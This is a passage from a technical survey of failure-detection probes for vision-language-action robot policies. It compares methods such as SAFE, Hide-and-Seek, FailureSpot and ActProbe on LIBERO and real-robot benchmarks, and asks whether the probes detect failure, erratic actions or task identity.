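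In the rollout with the late drop, copying the rollout's label to every step would set the target to 1 throughout the carry. Temporal-difference learning instead sets the target to the probe's own prediction one step later, which stays near 0.2 while the grasp holds and jumps only just before the drop. That prediction reflects every training rollout that passed through a similar state, including those that succeeded, so it varies less than a single outcome. But the targets are wrong whenever the later predictions are wrong, and information about the outcome has to spread backwards from the end of the rollout.

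Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of VLA and benchmark, each with 21 random splits into seen and unseen tasks. Training *SAFE*'s LSTM this way improved its Brier score on unseen tasks in five of the six combinations. The score fell from 0.172 to 0.097 for π0 on LIBERO-10, and from 0.288 to 0.215 on the real Franka robot. Half of the Franka rollouts are failures, and the original LSTM did worse on them than a constant score of 0.5, which would get 0.25.

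The ranking of rollouts did not improve as reliably. The LSTM's ROC-AUC on unseen tasks rose from 65.0% to 82.9% for π0 on LIBERO-10 and from 56.7% to 68.4% on the Franka, but it fell by about four points for OpenVLA and for UniVLA, another token-based model, on LIBERO-10. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also trained an MLP with *SAFE*'s architecture, once with cross-entropy on copied labels and once with temporal differences. Temporal differences lowered its ROC-AUC on unseen tasks in all six settings, by up to 8.5 points, even though its Brier score improved slightly in five of them. Scores that move closer to the average failure rate can have a smaller squared error without ranking rollouts better. The method is therefore most useful for reading the score as a probability. The evidence supports using it for ranking only with an LSTM, and only in some settings.

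### Finding the onset without annotation

Hide-and-Seek, the method of Park and colleagues, also trains on rollout labels alone, but it doesn't require every step of a failed rollout to score high. It assumes only that at least one step should. For each pair of a failed rollout F and a successful rollout S, the first loss compares their highest scores:

L_inter = max(0, m − max s(F) + max s(S)).

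The loss is zero once the failed rollout's peak score exceeds the successful one's by the margin m. Park and colleagues set m = 1 in simulation. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, the loss then reaches zero only if the failed rollout peaks at exactly 1 and the successful one at exactly 0, so in practice training keeps pushing the peaks apart.

Only the peaks receive a training signal, so this loss alone leaves the rest of the scores free. The second loss applies to failed rollouts and uses an inferred onset, the step where the score rises most sharply:

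t* = the step t with the largest sₜ − sₜ₋₁,

L_intra = max(0, m′ − mean score from t* onwards + mean score before t*).

Suppose a failed rollout has the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and a successful one peaks at 0.4. The first loss is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. The failed rollout's score rises most at the third step, and its mean is 0.65 from that step on and 0.2 before it. With m′ = 0.5, which Park and colleagues use for π0, the second loss is 0.5 − 0.65 + 0.2 = 0.05.

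Early in training, the scores are random and the onset inferred from them is meaningless, so training adds the second loss only after 50 passes over the data, with a small weight (0.1 for OpenVLA and 0.005 for π0). Most of the benefit comes from the first loss, which compares peaks. Averaged over seen and unseen tasks on LIBERO-10, the first loss alone gave a balanced accuracy of 82.5% for OpenVLA and 85.6% for π0, and both losses together gave 84.3% and 88.8%. The second loss alone gave only about 60%.

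Hide-and-Seek mostly beats *SAFE* on unseen tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over three alarm thresholds.

| VLA and unseen tasks | Hide-and-Seek | *SAFE*, MLP | *SAFE*, LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 83.4% | 77.5% | 68.6% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 89.2% | 80.1% | 60.9% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 71.3% | 64.1% | 48.4% |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 91.4% | 79.7% | 71.4% |
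| π0.5, real robot, kitchen objects | 97.2% | 87.8% | 59.5% |

On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, a simple nearest-neighbour method reached 70.4%, so the lead there is less than a point. The real-robot tests used one unseen task per category at a time, with 40 rollouts each. On seen cube tasks, *SAFE*'s MLP scored 99.2% and Hide-and-Seek scored 96.6%.

To test whether copied labels were the problem, Park and colleagues trained their own LSTM with copied labels and a margin loss on every step. This lowered its balanced accuracy by 19.4 points for OpenVLA, to about 65%, and by 18.6 points for π0, to about 70%. Yet *SAFE*'s MLP, which also uses copied labels, averaged about 80% and 84% on the same benchmark. Copied labels therefore seem to harm an LSTM trained on about 200 rollouts much more than an MLP with a running total, and the 19-point drop overstates their harm in general.

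The inferred onset is close to the annotated one on average. For OpenVLA, it came 41.7% of the way through a failed rollout, compared with 40.1% for GPT-5.2's annotation. For π0, the figures were 47.0% and 47.8%. Similar averages could hide large errors in both directions, so a second test is more informative. Park and colleagues replaced the inferred onset in the second loss with the annotated one. On unseen tasks, this changed balanced accuracy from 83.4% to 83.6% for OpenVLA and from 89.2% to 92.4% for π0, but on seen π0 tasks it lowered accuracy by about three points. Using the step with the highest score as the onset instead reduced accuracy on unseen tasks to 80.3% for OpenVLA and 85.4% for π0. The sharpest rise is therefore an adequate estimate of the onset for this loss, even if it is off in individual rollouts.

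Hide-and-Seek raised alarms before the annotated onset, by 2% to 8% of the rollout's length on average. *SAFE*'s MLP raised them 27% of the length after it on unseen OpenVLA tasks, a delay Park and colleagues attribute to the MLP's running total. These averages cover only the failures each detector caught.

However, Hide-and-Seek only partly adopts "failing now" as its target. In the rollout with the recovered slip, the score would probably peak while the pot is out of the gripper, and the first loss pushes that peak down because the rollout succeeded. Park and colleagues intend this, and they cite a brief hesitation from which the robot recovers as an example of a false alarm to suppress.

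### Annotating only the uncertain rollouts

Ma and colleagues do choose "failing now", and pay for it with annotation. To keep the amount small, FailureSpot first trains a probe on pseudo-labels, which are rough labels computed automatically from the VLA's actions. They combine three signals:

- The inconsistency c between successive action chunks. π0 executes five actions before predicting again, so actions 6 to 10 of the old chunk cover the same moments as actions 1 to 5 of the new one, and c is the average distance between them.
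- The average size r of all actions in the chunk.
- The average size r′ of the actions that the robot executes.

To each signal they add its moving average, written with a bar, which keeps 80% of its previous value at every step. The pseudo-label is the weighted sum

(c + c̄) + η₁(r + r̄) + η₂(r′ + r̄′),

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An MLP or LSTM learns to predict it from the VLA's hidden states. The probe then scores the training rollouts, and Ma and colleagues pick those where its output is most uncertain, measured by the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) averaged over all steps. They annotate these rollouts step by step, up to a budget of 15%, and continue training on them.

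The pseudo-labels are poor on their own. Ma and colleagues evaluate step-level ROC-AUC, which compares single steps instead of whole rollouts. For π0 on unseen tasks, an MLP trained only on pseudo-labels reached 30.7%, far below chance. One likely reason is that π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces very consistent action chunks and hence low values of c. The formula also can't assign high pseudo-labels to both very large and very small movements, although Ma and colleagues want to catch both erratic and frozen arms. With positive weights, a frozen arm gets a low pseudo-label. The MLP's scores are still informative, since reversing them would give 69.3%, and this may be why the pretraining helps once real labels correct its direction.

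After annotation, the MLP reached 90.5% for π0 on unseen tasks, compared with 76.6% for *SAFE*'s MLP. The same network reached 61.8% when trained on as many step labels but without pretraining or selection. Annotating randomly chosen rollouts gave 78.3%, so the selection matters. FailureSpot also improved rollout-level ROC-AUC for π0, from 67.7% to 81.8%. For π0-FAST, the step-level gain was smaller, from 81.9% to 85.8%.

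On OpenVLA, FailureSpot did not improve rollout-level scores. Its LSTM scored 56.1% on unseen tasks, against 57.2% for *SAFE*'s, and was also about a point behind at the step level. Ma and colleagues suggest that the consistency signal works poorly there because OpenVLA's single-action predictions never overlap. Their ablation supports this. When they pretrained the LSTM on copied rollout labels instead of pseudo-labels, with everything else unchanged, its rollout-level score rose to 64.4%, while its step-level score hardly changed.

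FailureSpot's 14-point lead over *SAFE* on π0 also needs care, because the test scores predictions of step labels, which FailureSpot trains on and *SAFE* does not. It is more surprising that *SAFE*'s MLP reached 76.6% without step labels, but some of that score may reflect elapsed time, since its running total can only rise and failure steps come late in a rollout.

### Training on the run-up to the mistake

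Podolinsky and colleagues want an alarm before the mistake, but neither "failing now" labels nor copied labels directly train a probe to give one. They suspected that a probe trained on steps after the onset learns what a failed attempt looks like, such as a dropped object, instead of what leads to one. To test this, they trained VLA-TuG with four labellings of the failed rollouts, always labelling every step of the successful rollouts 0.

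| Labelling | More than 2.4 s before onset | Last 2.4 s before onset | After onset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-onset | 1 | 1 | left out |
| Onset window | 0 | 1 | left out |
| Post-onset | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole rollout | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pre-onset and onset-window labellings leave out later steps instead of labelling them 0 (success), because marking a visibly failed attempt as a success would give the probe misleading training labels. The next table gives the early-detection area on unseen tasks, where chance is 20%. The "new combinations" row covers tasks that combine familiar skills and objects in unfamiliar ways. The figures after ± are standard deviations across data splits.

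| Unseen tasks | Pre-onset | Onset window | Post-onset | Whole rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 ± 7.0 | 25.5 ± 9.0 | 17.0 ± 3.4 | 21.6 ± 3.9 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 47.0 ± 0.6 | 36.6 ± 5.7 | 25.0 ± 0.3 | 31.3 ± 3.1 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 ± 1.2 | 39.9 ± 6.6 | 31.3 ± 0.9 | 38.4 ± 2.9 |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 47.9 ± 20.9 | 45.4 ± 14.6 | 50.2 ± 11.0 | 52.0 ± 14.9 |
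| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47.4 ± 13.5 | 39.5 ± 10.7 | 41.8 ± 11.8 | 43.8 ± 10.9 |

On new skills, whole-rollout labels do barely better than chance and post-onset labels do slightly worse. This bears on the argument about label noise, because pre-onset and whole-rollout labels both mark normal early behaviour as failure and differ only after the onset, when the robot has clearly failed. Leaving out the steps after the onset nearly doubled the area, so including them hurt early detection. The labellings that mark early behaviour as normal also did worse than pre-onset labels.

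On LIBERO-10, the differences on unseen tasks fall within the variation between splits, and whole-rollout labels have the highest average for π0.5. The benchmarks may differ because of how much of a failed rollout comes after the onset of failure. The failure times that Podolinsky and colleagues list for each failure mode imply an average onset about 12 seconds into a LIBERO-X rollout and 10 or 11 seconds into a LIBERO-10 rollout. Rollouts that run out of time last 60 seconds on LIBERO-X and 26 on LIBERO-10. If other failed rollouts last as long, about 80% of a failed LIBERO-X rollout comes after the onset, compared with about 60% on LIBERO-10.

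Factors other than labels also affect performance. *SAFE*'s LSTM, retrained with whole-rollout labels, reached 30.1% on new skills, compared with 21.6% for VLA-TuG with the same labels. Pre-onset labels also have a drawback that the early-detection area does not measure. The probe never trains on a dropped object, so if it misses the warning signs, it may also miss the drop.

FailureSpot's step labels closely resemble the post-onset labelling, which did worst of the four on LIBERO-X, yet Ma and colleagues got their best results with them. The two findings are compatible because a score that rises before the failure improves one metric and worsens the other. Suppose the robot drops the pot at step 60, and one probe's score jumps at step 50 while another's jumps at step 61. The early true-positive rate counts the first probe as catching the failure and the second as missing it. Step-level ROC-AUC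 is higher for the second probe, because the first gives high scores to ten steps labelled normal.

Podolinsky and colleagues also tested FailureSpot directly, and it reached only 19.6% on new skills. This is weak evidence against the original method because no code for it was public, so they wrote their own version from the paper. They also ran it on different VLAs and on hidden states from a different part of the network.

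## What the hidden states encode about failure

A failure probe can work on an unseen task only if the hidden states of failing attempts have something in common across tasks. Gu and colleagues claim that VLAs contain high-level information about success and failure that is generic across tasks, and that the probe only has to read it out. Their plots of hidden states and their probes' scores on held-out tasks show that hidden states often differ between failing and successful attempts, but the difference could lie in what the camera sees, how the arm moves or how hard the task is.

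### The "failure zone"

Gu and colleagues ran t-SNE on the hidden states without giving it the outcomes, then coloured the points by outcome and by task. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the points from failed rollouts clustered in one region regardless of task. They call this region the "failure zone". They also traced two rollouts through the plot. The failed one starts outside the zone and enters it when the robot drops a pot halfway through, while the successful one never enters. π0 on LIBERO-10 also had a shared zone, but other settings looked different.

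| Policy and setting | Failures in the plot | How the policy usually fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | One shared zone | Actions become unstable and the arm moves into odd positions, out of the camera's view |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | Many small clusters | The arm freezes or shakes around one position in mid-task |
| π0-FAST, real Franka robot | No visible separation | Varied mistakes on 13 diverse tasks |

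The patterns in the plots match how each policy fails. If the arm swings out of view in every task, the camera images become more alike across tasks, and so do the hidden states computed from them. If the arm freezes, the VLA receives nearly the same image at every step, which would produce a tight cluster of hidden states. On the real robot, where the mistakes had less in common, no shared zone appeared, and every detector was weak on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest the same reason, that these failures have no unified meaning. A shared zone is therefore good evidence that a policy fails in similar ways across tasks, but weaker evidence that its hidden states represent failure in general.

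t-SNE also has limits of its own. It keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so a boundary can exist that the plot doesn't show. OpenVLA has no single zone, yet probes separate its failures from its successes on unseen tasks fairly well. The plots can also exaggerate the separation. Failed LIBERO rollouts run longer than successful ones, so any region that the hidden states reach only late in a rollout will contain mostly failures, whatever the cause.

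### Comparison with simpler scores

Gu and colleagues compared their probes with failure scores that need no trained classifier. The table gives ROC-AUC (%) on unseen tasks for their two probes and some of the best alternatives.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 |
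| Probe, LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 77.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| Action consistency, one sample | – | 81.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| Action consistency, ten samples | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| Gripper variance, ten samples | 64.5 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| Token uncertainty | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – | 61.6 |

The nearest-neighbour score uses the same hidden states as the probes. Every hidden state from the training rollouts is stored, and the score measures how much closer a new one is to the stored failures than to the stored successes. Action consistency is the agreement between overlapping action chunks, which OpenVLA doesn't produce. Token uncertainty is the negative log-probability of the least likely action token, and π0 has no action tokens.

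The averages therefore cover different benchmarks. On the three benchmarks where action consistency applies, the MLP averages 79.5%, so it leads the single-sample version by about six points instead of four. On the two token models, it averages 77.0%, about 15 points above token uncertainty.

Ten-sample action consistency and nearest neighbours both beat the learned probe for π0-FAST, and the variance of the gripper command beats it for π0 on LIBERO-10. The MLP's four-point average lead over nearest neighbours comes mostly from SimplerEnv, where the lead is 13.5 points, compared with less than one point across the three LIBERO settings. Each figure is an average over three splits of the tasks into seen and unseen, and the standard deviations for these two methods range from 5 to 17 points, so the small differences are weak evidence of which method is better.

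The strong nearest-neighbour score supports part of the claim. If a method that learns no weights comes this close, the distances between hidden states must carry clear information about failure.

Token uncertainty is a weak predictor of failure, even though OpenVLA and π0-FAST compute their token probabilities from the same last-layer vectors that the probe uses. Those vectors must therefore contain information about failure that is not reflected in the model's confidence in its next action. For example, after a missed grasp, the model may still assign high probability to the actions that carry the empty gripper to the plate.

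### Recognising the kind of failure

If hidden states represented failures in a general way, a probe should recognise a missed grasp on a task it has never seen. The mode head of VLA-TuG tests this. Podolinsky and colleagues report that its accuracy was about 34% to 36% on seen tasks and 25.5% on held-out LIBERO-X tasks, where it still beat a majority guess. On harder splits, accuracy fell to 22.6% for new combinations of skills and objects and 20.3% for new skills.

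Some of these errors come from timing. The prediction averages the head's outputs over the 2.4 seconds before the first alarm, when the type of mistake may not yet be apparent. When Podolinsky and colleagues used the head's output at the annotated failure time instead, accuracy on unseen tasks, averaged over failure modes, rose to only 30% to 31% in all three divisions.

On the real robot, the head identified the failure type correctly 54.3% of the time on seen tasks and 21.7% on unseen tasks, which is barely above chance. Taking its prediction at the true failure time lowered accuracy on unseen tasks to 12.1%. The head may have learned which mistakes are typical of which task. For example, only a task with a button can end in a failed press. The hidden states contain information about the type of failure, but little of what the head learns from it transfers to new tasks.

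### Four explanations for a successful probe

A probe that ranks failures above successes could be using at least four kinds of information.

| What the hidden state represents | Example | Result that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy's own failure | The attempt is no longer on course to succeed | A probe trained only on dropped objects also catches frozen arms and wrong objects |
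| A scene that looks wrong | A pot lying on its side | The score stays high when the instruction changes to a task for which the pot doesn't matter |
| An erratic or frozen action | The next chunk reverses the last one | A probe that receives only the actions does equally well |
| Difficulty | The target is hard to reach | The score is high before the arm moves, and it can't separate successes from failures that began in the same state |

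The first two explanations are hard to tell apart because most VLAs see only the current observation, so their hidden state can't record an earlier mistake. If an experimenter tips the pot over by hand, the VLA computes the same hidden state as if the robot had knocked it over. Dependence on the goal could distinguish a representation of failure from a representation of an odd scene. A pot on its side is a problem if the robot has to put the pot on the stove, but not if it has to close a drawer.

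A simpler way to test the scene explanation is to train the same probe on features from an image model that has never controlled a robot. If that probe predicted failure just as well, the VLA's processing would add nothing to the prediction. The baselines of Gu and colleagues all use the VLA's hidden states, token probabilities or actions, so they can't rule out the scene explanation.

Mahato and Ren's occlusion experiment rules out only the simplest version of the scene explanation, that the probe detects the black rectangle. Their logistic probe ranked steps within failed rollouts, and the rectangle was present both before and during the run-up to the mistake, so detecting it could not have helped the probe tell those steps apart. The probe also stayed above chance when they shifted the image instead of covering it. But Mahato and Ren note that it could still depend on a general sign of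 image degradation, or on how far the task has progressed.

Difficulty accounts for some early alarms. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, Gu and colleagues' MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first timestep, before the robot had made any mistake. A score at that point can only reflect the starting situation, including the task.

Zhu and colleagues' probe for OpenVLA in altered scenes had a ROC-AUC of 68.5% after ten actions. The predicted type of alteration, which is fixed at the start, reached 67.4% on its own, so the first ten actions added almost nothing. On the same 1,400 rollouts, the full probe reached 76.8% after 30 actions and 85.0% after 60. Difficulty fixed at the start can't explain this rise, so the later scores must reflect what happened during the attempt.

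### What hidden states add to the actions

Hidden states must contain information about the actions, because the model computes the actions from them, and a failure probe may be using that information. This explanation is the easiest to test because the actions can be observed without access to the model's internals. The test compares a probe on hidden states with a probe on actions, to see whether the first detects failures that the second misses.

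Even a simple measure of the actions can predict failure. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) measured how often the commands to a robot's joints reversed direction during an episode. This measure had a ROC-AUC of 93% for VQ-BeT and 79% for Diffusion Policy on a block-pushing task, and 91% for ACT on a two-armed cube transfer. Other measures worked for only some policies. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, reached 88% for VQ-BeT but 41% for Diffusion Policy, which tended to fail by stalling smoothly. These three policies are much smaller than OpenVLA or π0, and Gupta computed the measures over whole episodes, so the figures don't show whether failure can be predicted early. They do show that a high ROC-AUC from hidden states may reflect only shaky movement.

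*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a probe for VLAs from two measures, the mismatch between overlapping action chunks and the overall size of the current chunk. Both are much like the measures in FailureSpot's pseudo-labels. For OpenVLA, which has no overlap, the probe compares successive actions instead. A small LSTM with an MLP on top turns the two measures into a failure score. Huang and colleagues found that ActProbe beat the MLP version of *SAFE* by nine points on unseen tasks, but two other groups that retrained both detectors got different results.

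| Test on unseen tasks | Measure | ActProbe | *SAFE*, MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues, average of four settings | ROC-AUC over the first quarter of the rollout | 73.8% | 64.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, OpenVLA in altered scenes | ROC-AUC after 60 actions | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-10, π0.5 | Early-detection area | 26.7% | 39.9% |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-10, GR00T | Early-detection area | 30.1% | 39.2% |
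| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-X, new tasks | Early-detection area | 22.7% | 42.3% |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-X, new combinations | Early-detection area | 13.9% | 46.2% |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-X, new skills | Early-detection area | 13.6% | 23.5% |

Besides actions, ActProbe receives the elapsed time and an embedding of the instruction. Huang and colleagues tested the embedding's contribution with GR00T on five categories of household task in RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark. ActProbe averaged 76.8% with the correct instruction and 67.3% with none, compared with 65.7% for *SAFE*'s MLP, so most of its lead in this test came from the instruction. Without the instruction, it did worse than the MLP on pick-and-place and coffee tasks, and its only large advantage was on closing tasks, where the MLP scored 39.6%, below chance.

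Elapsed time could also have inflated the scores. A quarter of a long failed rollout covers more steps than a quarter of a short successful one, and a probe that takes elapsed time as an input may score higher because of that difference. *SAFE*'s running total may benefit in the same way.

The type of failure may explain why ActProbe did so badly on LIBERO-X. Podolinsky and colleagues report that the robot handled the wrong object in 37.0% of failures there and took the right object to the wrong place in another 12.3%. A robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong mug produces ordinary actions. Gupta argues more generally that no monitor that uses only actions can detect a valid movement towards the wrong target, because the error lies in the relation between action, image and instruction. On LIBERO-10, these two modes made up only 11% to 14% of failures, and ActProbe stayed above the 20% chance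 level.

Zhu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by training the same linear classifier on different sets of inputs. All figures are for OpenVLA after 60 actions.

| Inputs | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Type of alteration | 67.4% |
| Actions | 77.6% |
| Actions and type of alteration | 79.1% |
| Hidden states and type of alteration | 83.4% |
| All three | 85.0% |

Adding hidden states to the other inputs raised the ROC-AUC by 5.9 points, while adding actions raised it by only 1.5. Most of the information about failure in the actions is therefore also in the hidden states, which contain additional information about it. The most useful action features measured how much the movement command changed from one step to the next. Without them, the score of the classifier that used actions and type of alteration fell from 79.1% to 70.6%. This fits the shaking that Gu and colleagues saw in OpenVLA's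 failures.

The comparison may overstate what hidden states add, because the action inputs are only 14 summary numbers and a fuller description of the movement might narrow the gap. In *FailPatch*, however, a probe on hidden states still did better than one given the complete predicted actions.

Actions, unlike hidden states, mean roughly the same thing in different models. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on GR00T and applied it unchanged to π0.5, where it reached between 58% and 70% across six categories of task. A probe on hidden states depends on one model's internal coordinates, so there is no reason to expect it to work unchanged on another model.

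Erratic movement thus explains a substantial part, but not all, of what probes detect. The extra information in the hidden states is probably about the scene and how well it fits the instruction. That would explain why the hidden states help most when the robot moves normally towards the wrong thing, and the model would not need to represent failure itself.

### Does the policy use the information?

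A probe can detect failure from a VLA's hidden state even if the VLA doesn't use that information. Suppose the last hidden state has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the final projection computes the velocity as v = 3x₁. If x₂ is 1 in failing attempts and 0 in all others, a probe that reads x₂ classifies every attempt correctly, but changing x₂ has no effect on how the robot moves.

The hidden states of real VLAs can contain such unused information. A transformer layer adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so details of the image can remain in the last layer even if they have no use there. In π0, a final linear projection then turns each vector into a velocity with far fewer numbers, so it must ignore some directions of the vector. Gu and colleagues read the vectors just before this projection, so their probe may rely on directions that can't affect the action. The same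 information could still have influenced the action through earlier layers, but a probe on the last layer can't show whether it did.

The policy may use some of the information about failure in its hidden states, since a robot that tries again after a missed grasp must respond to the difference between a full gripper and an empty one. But Zhu and colleagues saw OpenVLA issue lifting and transport commands as if it had grasped an object that was not secure. If a probe flags such a rollout because the gripper is empty, the hidden state encoded that fact but the action did not reflect it.

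To find out whether a policy uses some piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and watch what the robot does. Mahato and Ren do not change the activations, so they claim only that a linear probe can decode the label. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Alonso and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish observability from controllability. They define a feature as any measurable attribute of the robot's behaviour, such as the direction of a movement or the type of grasp. A feature is observable if some function of a layer's activations recovers it, and controllable if changing those activations can push it towards a chosen value. They propose linear functions for both. Success or failure would count as a feature of a whole rollout, and a failure probe is an observer for that feature, but the probe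 does not show whether the feature is controllable.

Most of the causal evidence so far comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into parts that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder approximates the hidden state x as

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ,

where b is a constant vector, each uᵢ is a fixed direction and each αᵢ is the strength of one feature. There are more directions than numbers in x, but training penalises the sum of the strengths, so only a few are above zero at any time. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as "gripper near the bowl".

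Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, applied this to three VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0.5. They listed concepts in advance and named a feature after one only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active, including in rollouts not used for naming. To test whether a feature influences the policy's actions, they held the feature at a high value while the robot ran. In OpenVLA, the robot moved in the named direction in at most 25% of steps before the intervention. During it, the share rose to between 92% and 100% for 12 of 14 motion concepts. Random features held at the same strength had no such effect.

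The interventions provide strong causal evidence that OpenVLA's hidden states contain features that drive the next action, as the action explanation requires. They tested motion concepts such as "arm going down next", so they aren't evidence for a feature that represents failure.

Ahmed and colleagues also show that a detector may not need a feature that represents failure. Their detector is a linear classifier that uses which named features are active, how long they have been active and how often they switch on and off. On π0.5 it reached a ROC-AUC of 99.1%, compared with 98.8% for the full activations. In their example, a robot closes its gripper before reaching a bowl, so the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not. Both features are ordinary parts of controlling the arm, and only their combination indicates a problem. A probe could learn many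 such combinations even if the policy does not represent anywhere that the attempt is failing.

Researchers disagree about how general these features are. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues (2026) found interpretable and steerable features in π0.5 and OpenVLA, but judged that most were memorised, meaning active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the scarcity of general features to Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged all the vectors of a frame into one before splitting it into features. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) finds that the effect of such averaging depends on the architecture. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that a policy's features separate cleanly into transferable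 concepts.

The dispute matters for failure probes because many of them also take averaged vectors as input. If most features in an average belong to particular scenes, a probe can fit its training tasks in many ways, few of which carry over to new tasks. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) trains a classifier on hand-checked examples to sort sparse features by their activity, such as how many episodes they appear in and how long they stay active. Checking whether each feature that a failure probe relies on becomes active before or after a visible mistake would help show whether the probe is forecasting failure or reacting to a scene that already looks wrong.

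*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closest to a causal test of failure features. It identifies sparse features that are more active in one kind of failure, which it calls state hallucination, and others that are more active in clean successes. As its title states, unlearning reduces these failures. But a feature whose removal prevents failures was probably helping to cause them, and such a feature need not represent failure. For example, a feature that makes the policy act as if the gripper held a cup would be an excellent input for a failure probe, even though it would wrongly represent success when the policy fails.

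An experiment could separate these cases by borrowing a method from *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, which records a policy's activations in one task and scene and injects them while the policy works on another. Here, the experimenter would inject only the direction a failure probe has learned into a rollout that is going well. If the robot stopped or tried its grasp again, the policy would be using the direction as a sign of failure. If the robot began to fail, the direction would be a cause of failure. If nothing changed, the probe would be reading information the policy does not use.

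## Whether probes learn the task instead of the failure

A probe might perform well without detecting failure, by recognising which task the robot is doing. If the robot fails at some tasks much more often than others, a probe can rank most failures above most successes by giving every rollout of a hard task a high score and every rollout of an easy task a low one. These scores would not help anyone decide whether to stop a particular attempt, because every attempt at the same task gets the same score.

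### How a task label can pass for a failure score

A failure probe on a VLA could learn to recognize the task instead of the failure, for three reasons. First, tasks differ in failure rate. In SimplerEnv, the reproduction of π0 that Gu and colleagues tested put an eggplant in a basket in 88% of rollouts but stacked two cubes in only 43%. Second, hidden states identify the task, because a VLA has to represent an instruction to follow it. Third, training on outcomes rewards any feature that predicts the outcome, especially when the rollout label also covers the first step, where the probe has only the instruction and the starting scene to use.

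*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) raised the same objection to failure predictors for language-model agents, which carry out software tasks over many turns. To illustrate the argument with two tasks, suppose a robot attempts task A and task B 100 times each, and fails 20% of the time on A and 80% on B. A score based only on the task gives every rollout of A 0.2 and every rollout of B 0.8. Pairing each of the 100 failures with each of the 100 successes gives 10,000 pairs.

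| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | A | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | Failure |
| B | B | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | Tie |
| A | A | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | Tie |
| A | B | 20 × 20 = 400 | Success |

Ties count half, so the ROC-AUC over all rollouts is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 80%. Within either task, every pair is a tie and the ROC-AUC is 50%. In general,

pooled AUC = w · (within-task AUC) + (1 − w) · (cross-task AUC),

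where w is the share of pairs in which both rollouts come from the same task. Here w is 32%, and the cross-task AUC is 6,400 / 6,800 = 94%. With K tasks and equally many rollouts of each, w is at most 1/K, so pooled scores depend less and less on within-task ranking as a benchmark grows. In the agent benchmarks of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, w was below 0.1%. On one of them, a score based only on how often the same model had failed the same task reached a pooled ROC-AUC of 94.5%.

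A score that depends only on the task can still do well on measures of early detection, because an alarm at the first step always counts as early. In the two-task example, the task-only score catches 80% of failures at a false-positive rate of 20%. Its early-detection area is 61%, compared with 20% for chance.

By the same calculation from published success rates on SimplerEnv, a score equal to each task's failure rate would have a pooled ROC-AUC of about 69% over the four Google Robot tasks and 73% over the four WidowX tasks. A probe's pooled ROC-AUC on this benchmark therefore has to exceed roughly 70%, rather than the 50% expected by chance, to be evidence that the probe does more than recognize the task.

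### Whether the published scores pool tasks

Neither *SAFE* nor the README of its code repository specifies whether Gu and colleagues compute ROC-AUC over all test rollouts together or separately for each task. They mention averaging over robots and random splits but not over tasks, which suggests that they pooled the rollouts. If they did, each unseen-task score on LIBERO-10 covers three tasks, and at most a third of its success-failure pairs contain two rollouts of the same task.

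The SimplerEnv results are the best evidence that a probe can detect something about the individual attempt. Gu and colleagues held out one task per robot and computed the metrics for each robot separately, so each unseen-task score covers attempts at a single task. A probe that recognized only the task would score exactly 50% there, but the MLP reached 84.8% and the LSTM 80.1%. On seen tasks the MLP reached 89.5%, while a probe that recognized only the task would score at most about 74%, whichever three tasks were seen.

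These results don't show that the probe can predict failure in advance. SimplerEnv rollouts continue to the time limit even after a success, and the ROC-AUC uses the peak score of the whole rollout. A probe could therefore do well by recognising, near the end, whether the eggplant is in the basket. That would be information about the attempt rather than the task, but it would come too late to prevent a failure. Starting positions also vary at random within a task, so some of the 84.8% may reflect how hard the starting position was.

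### Elapsed time

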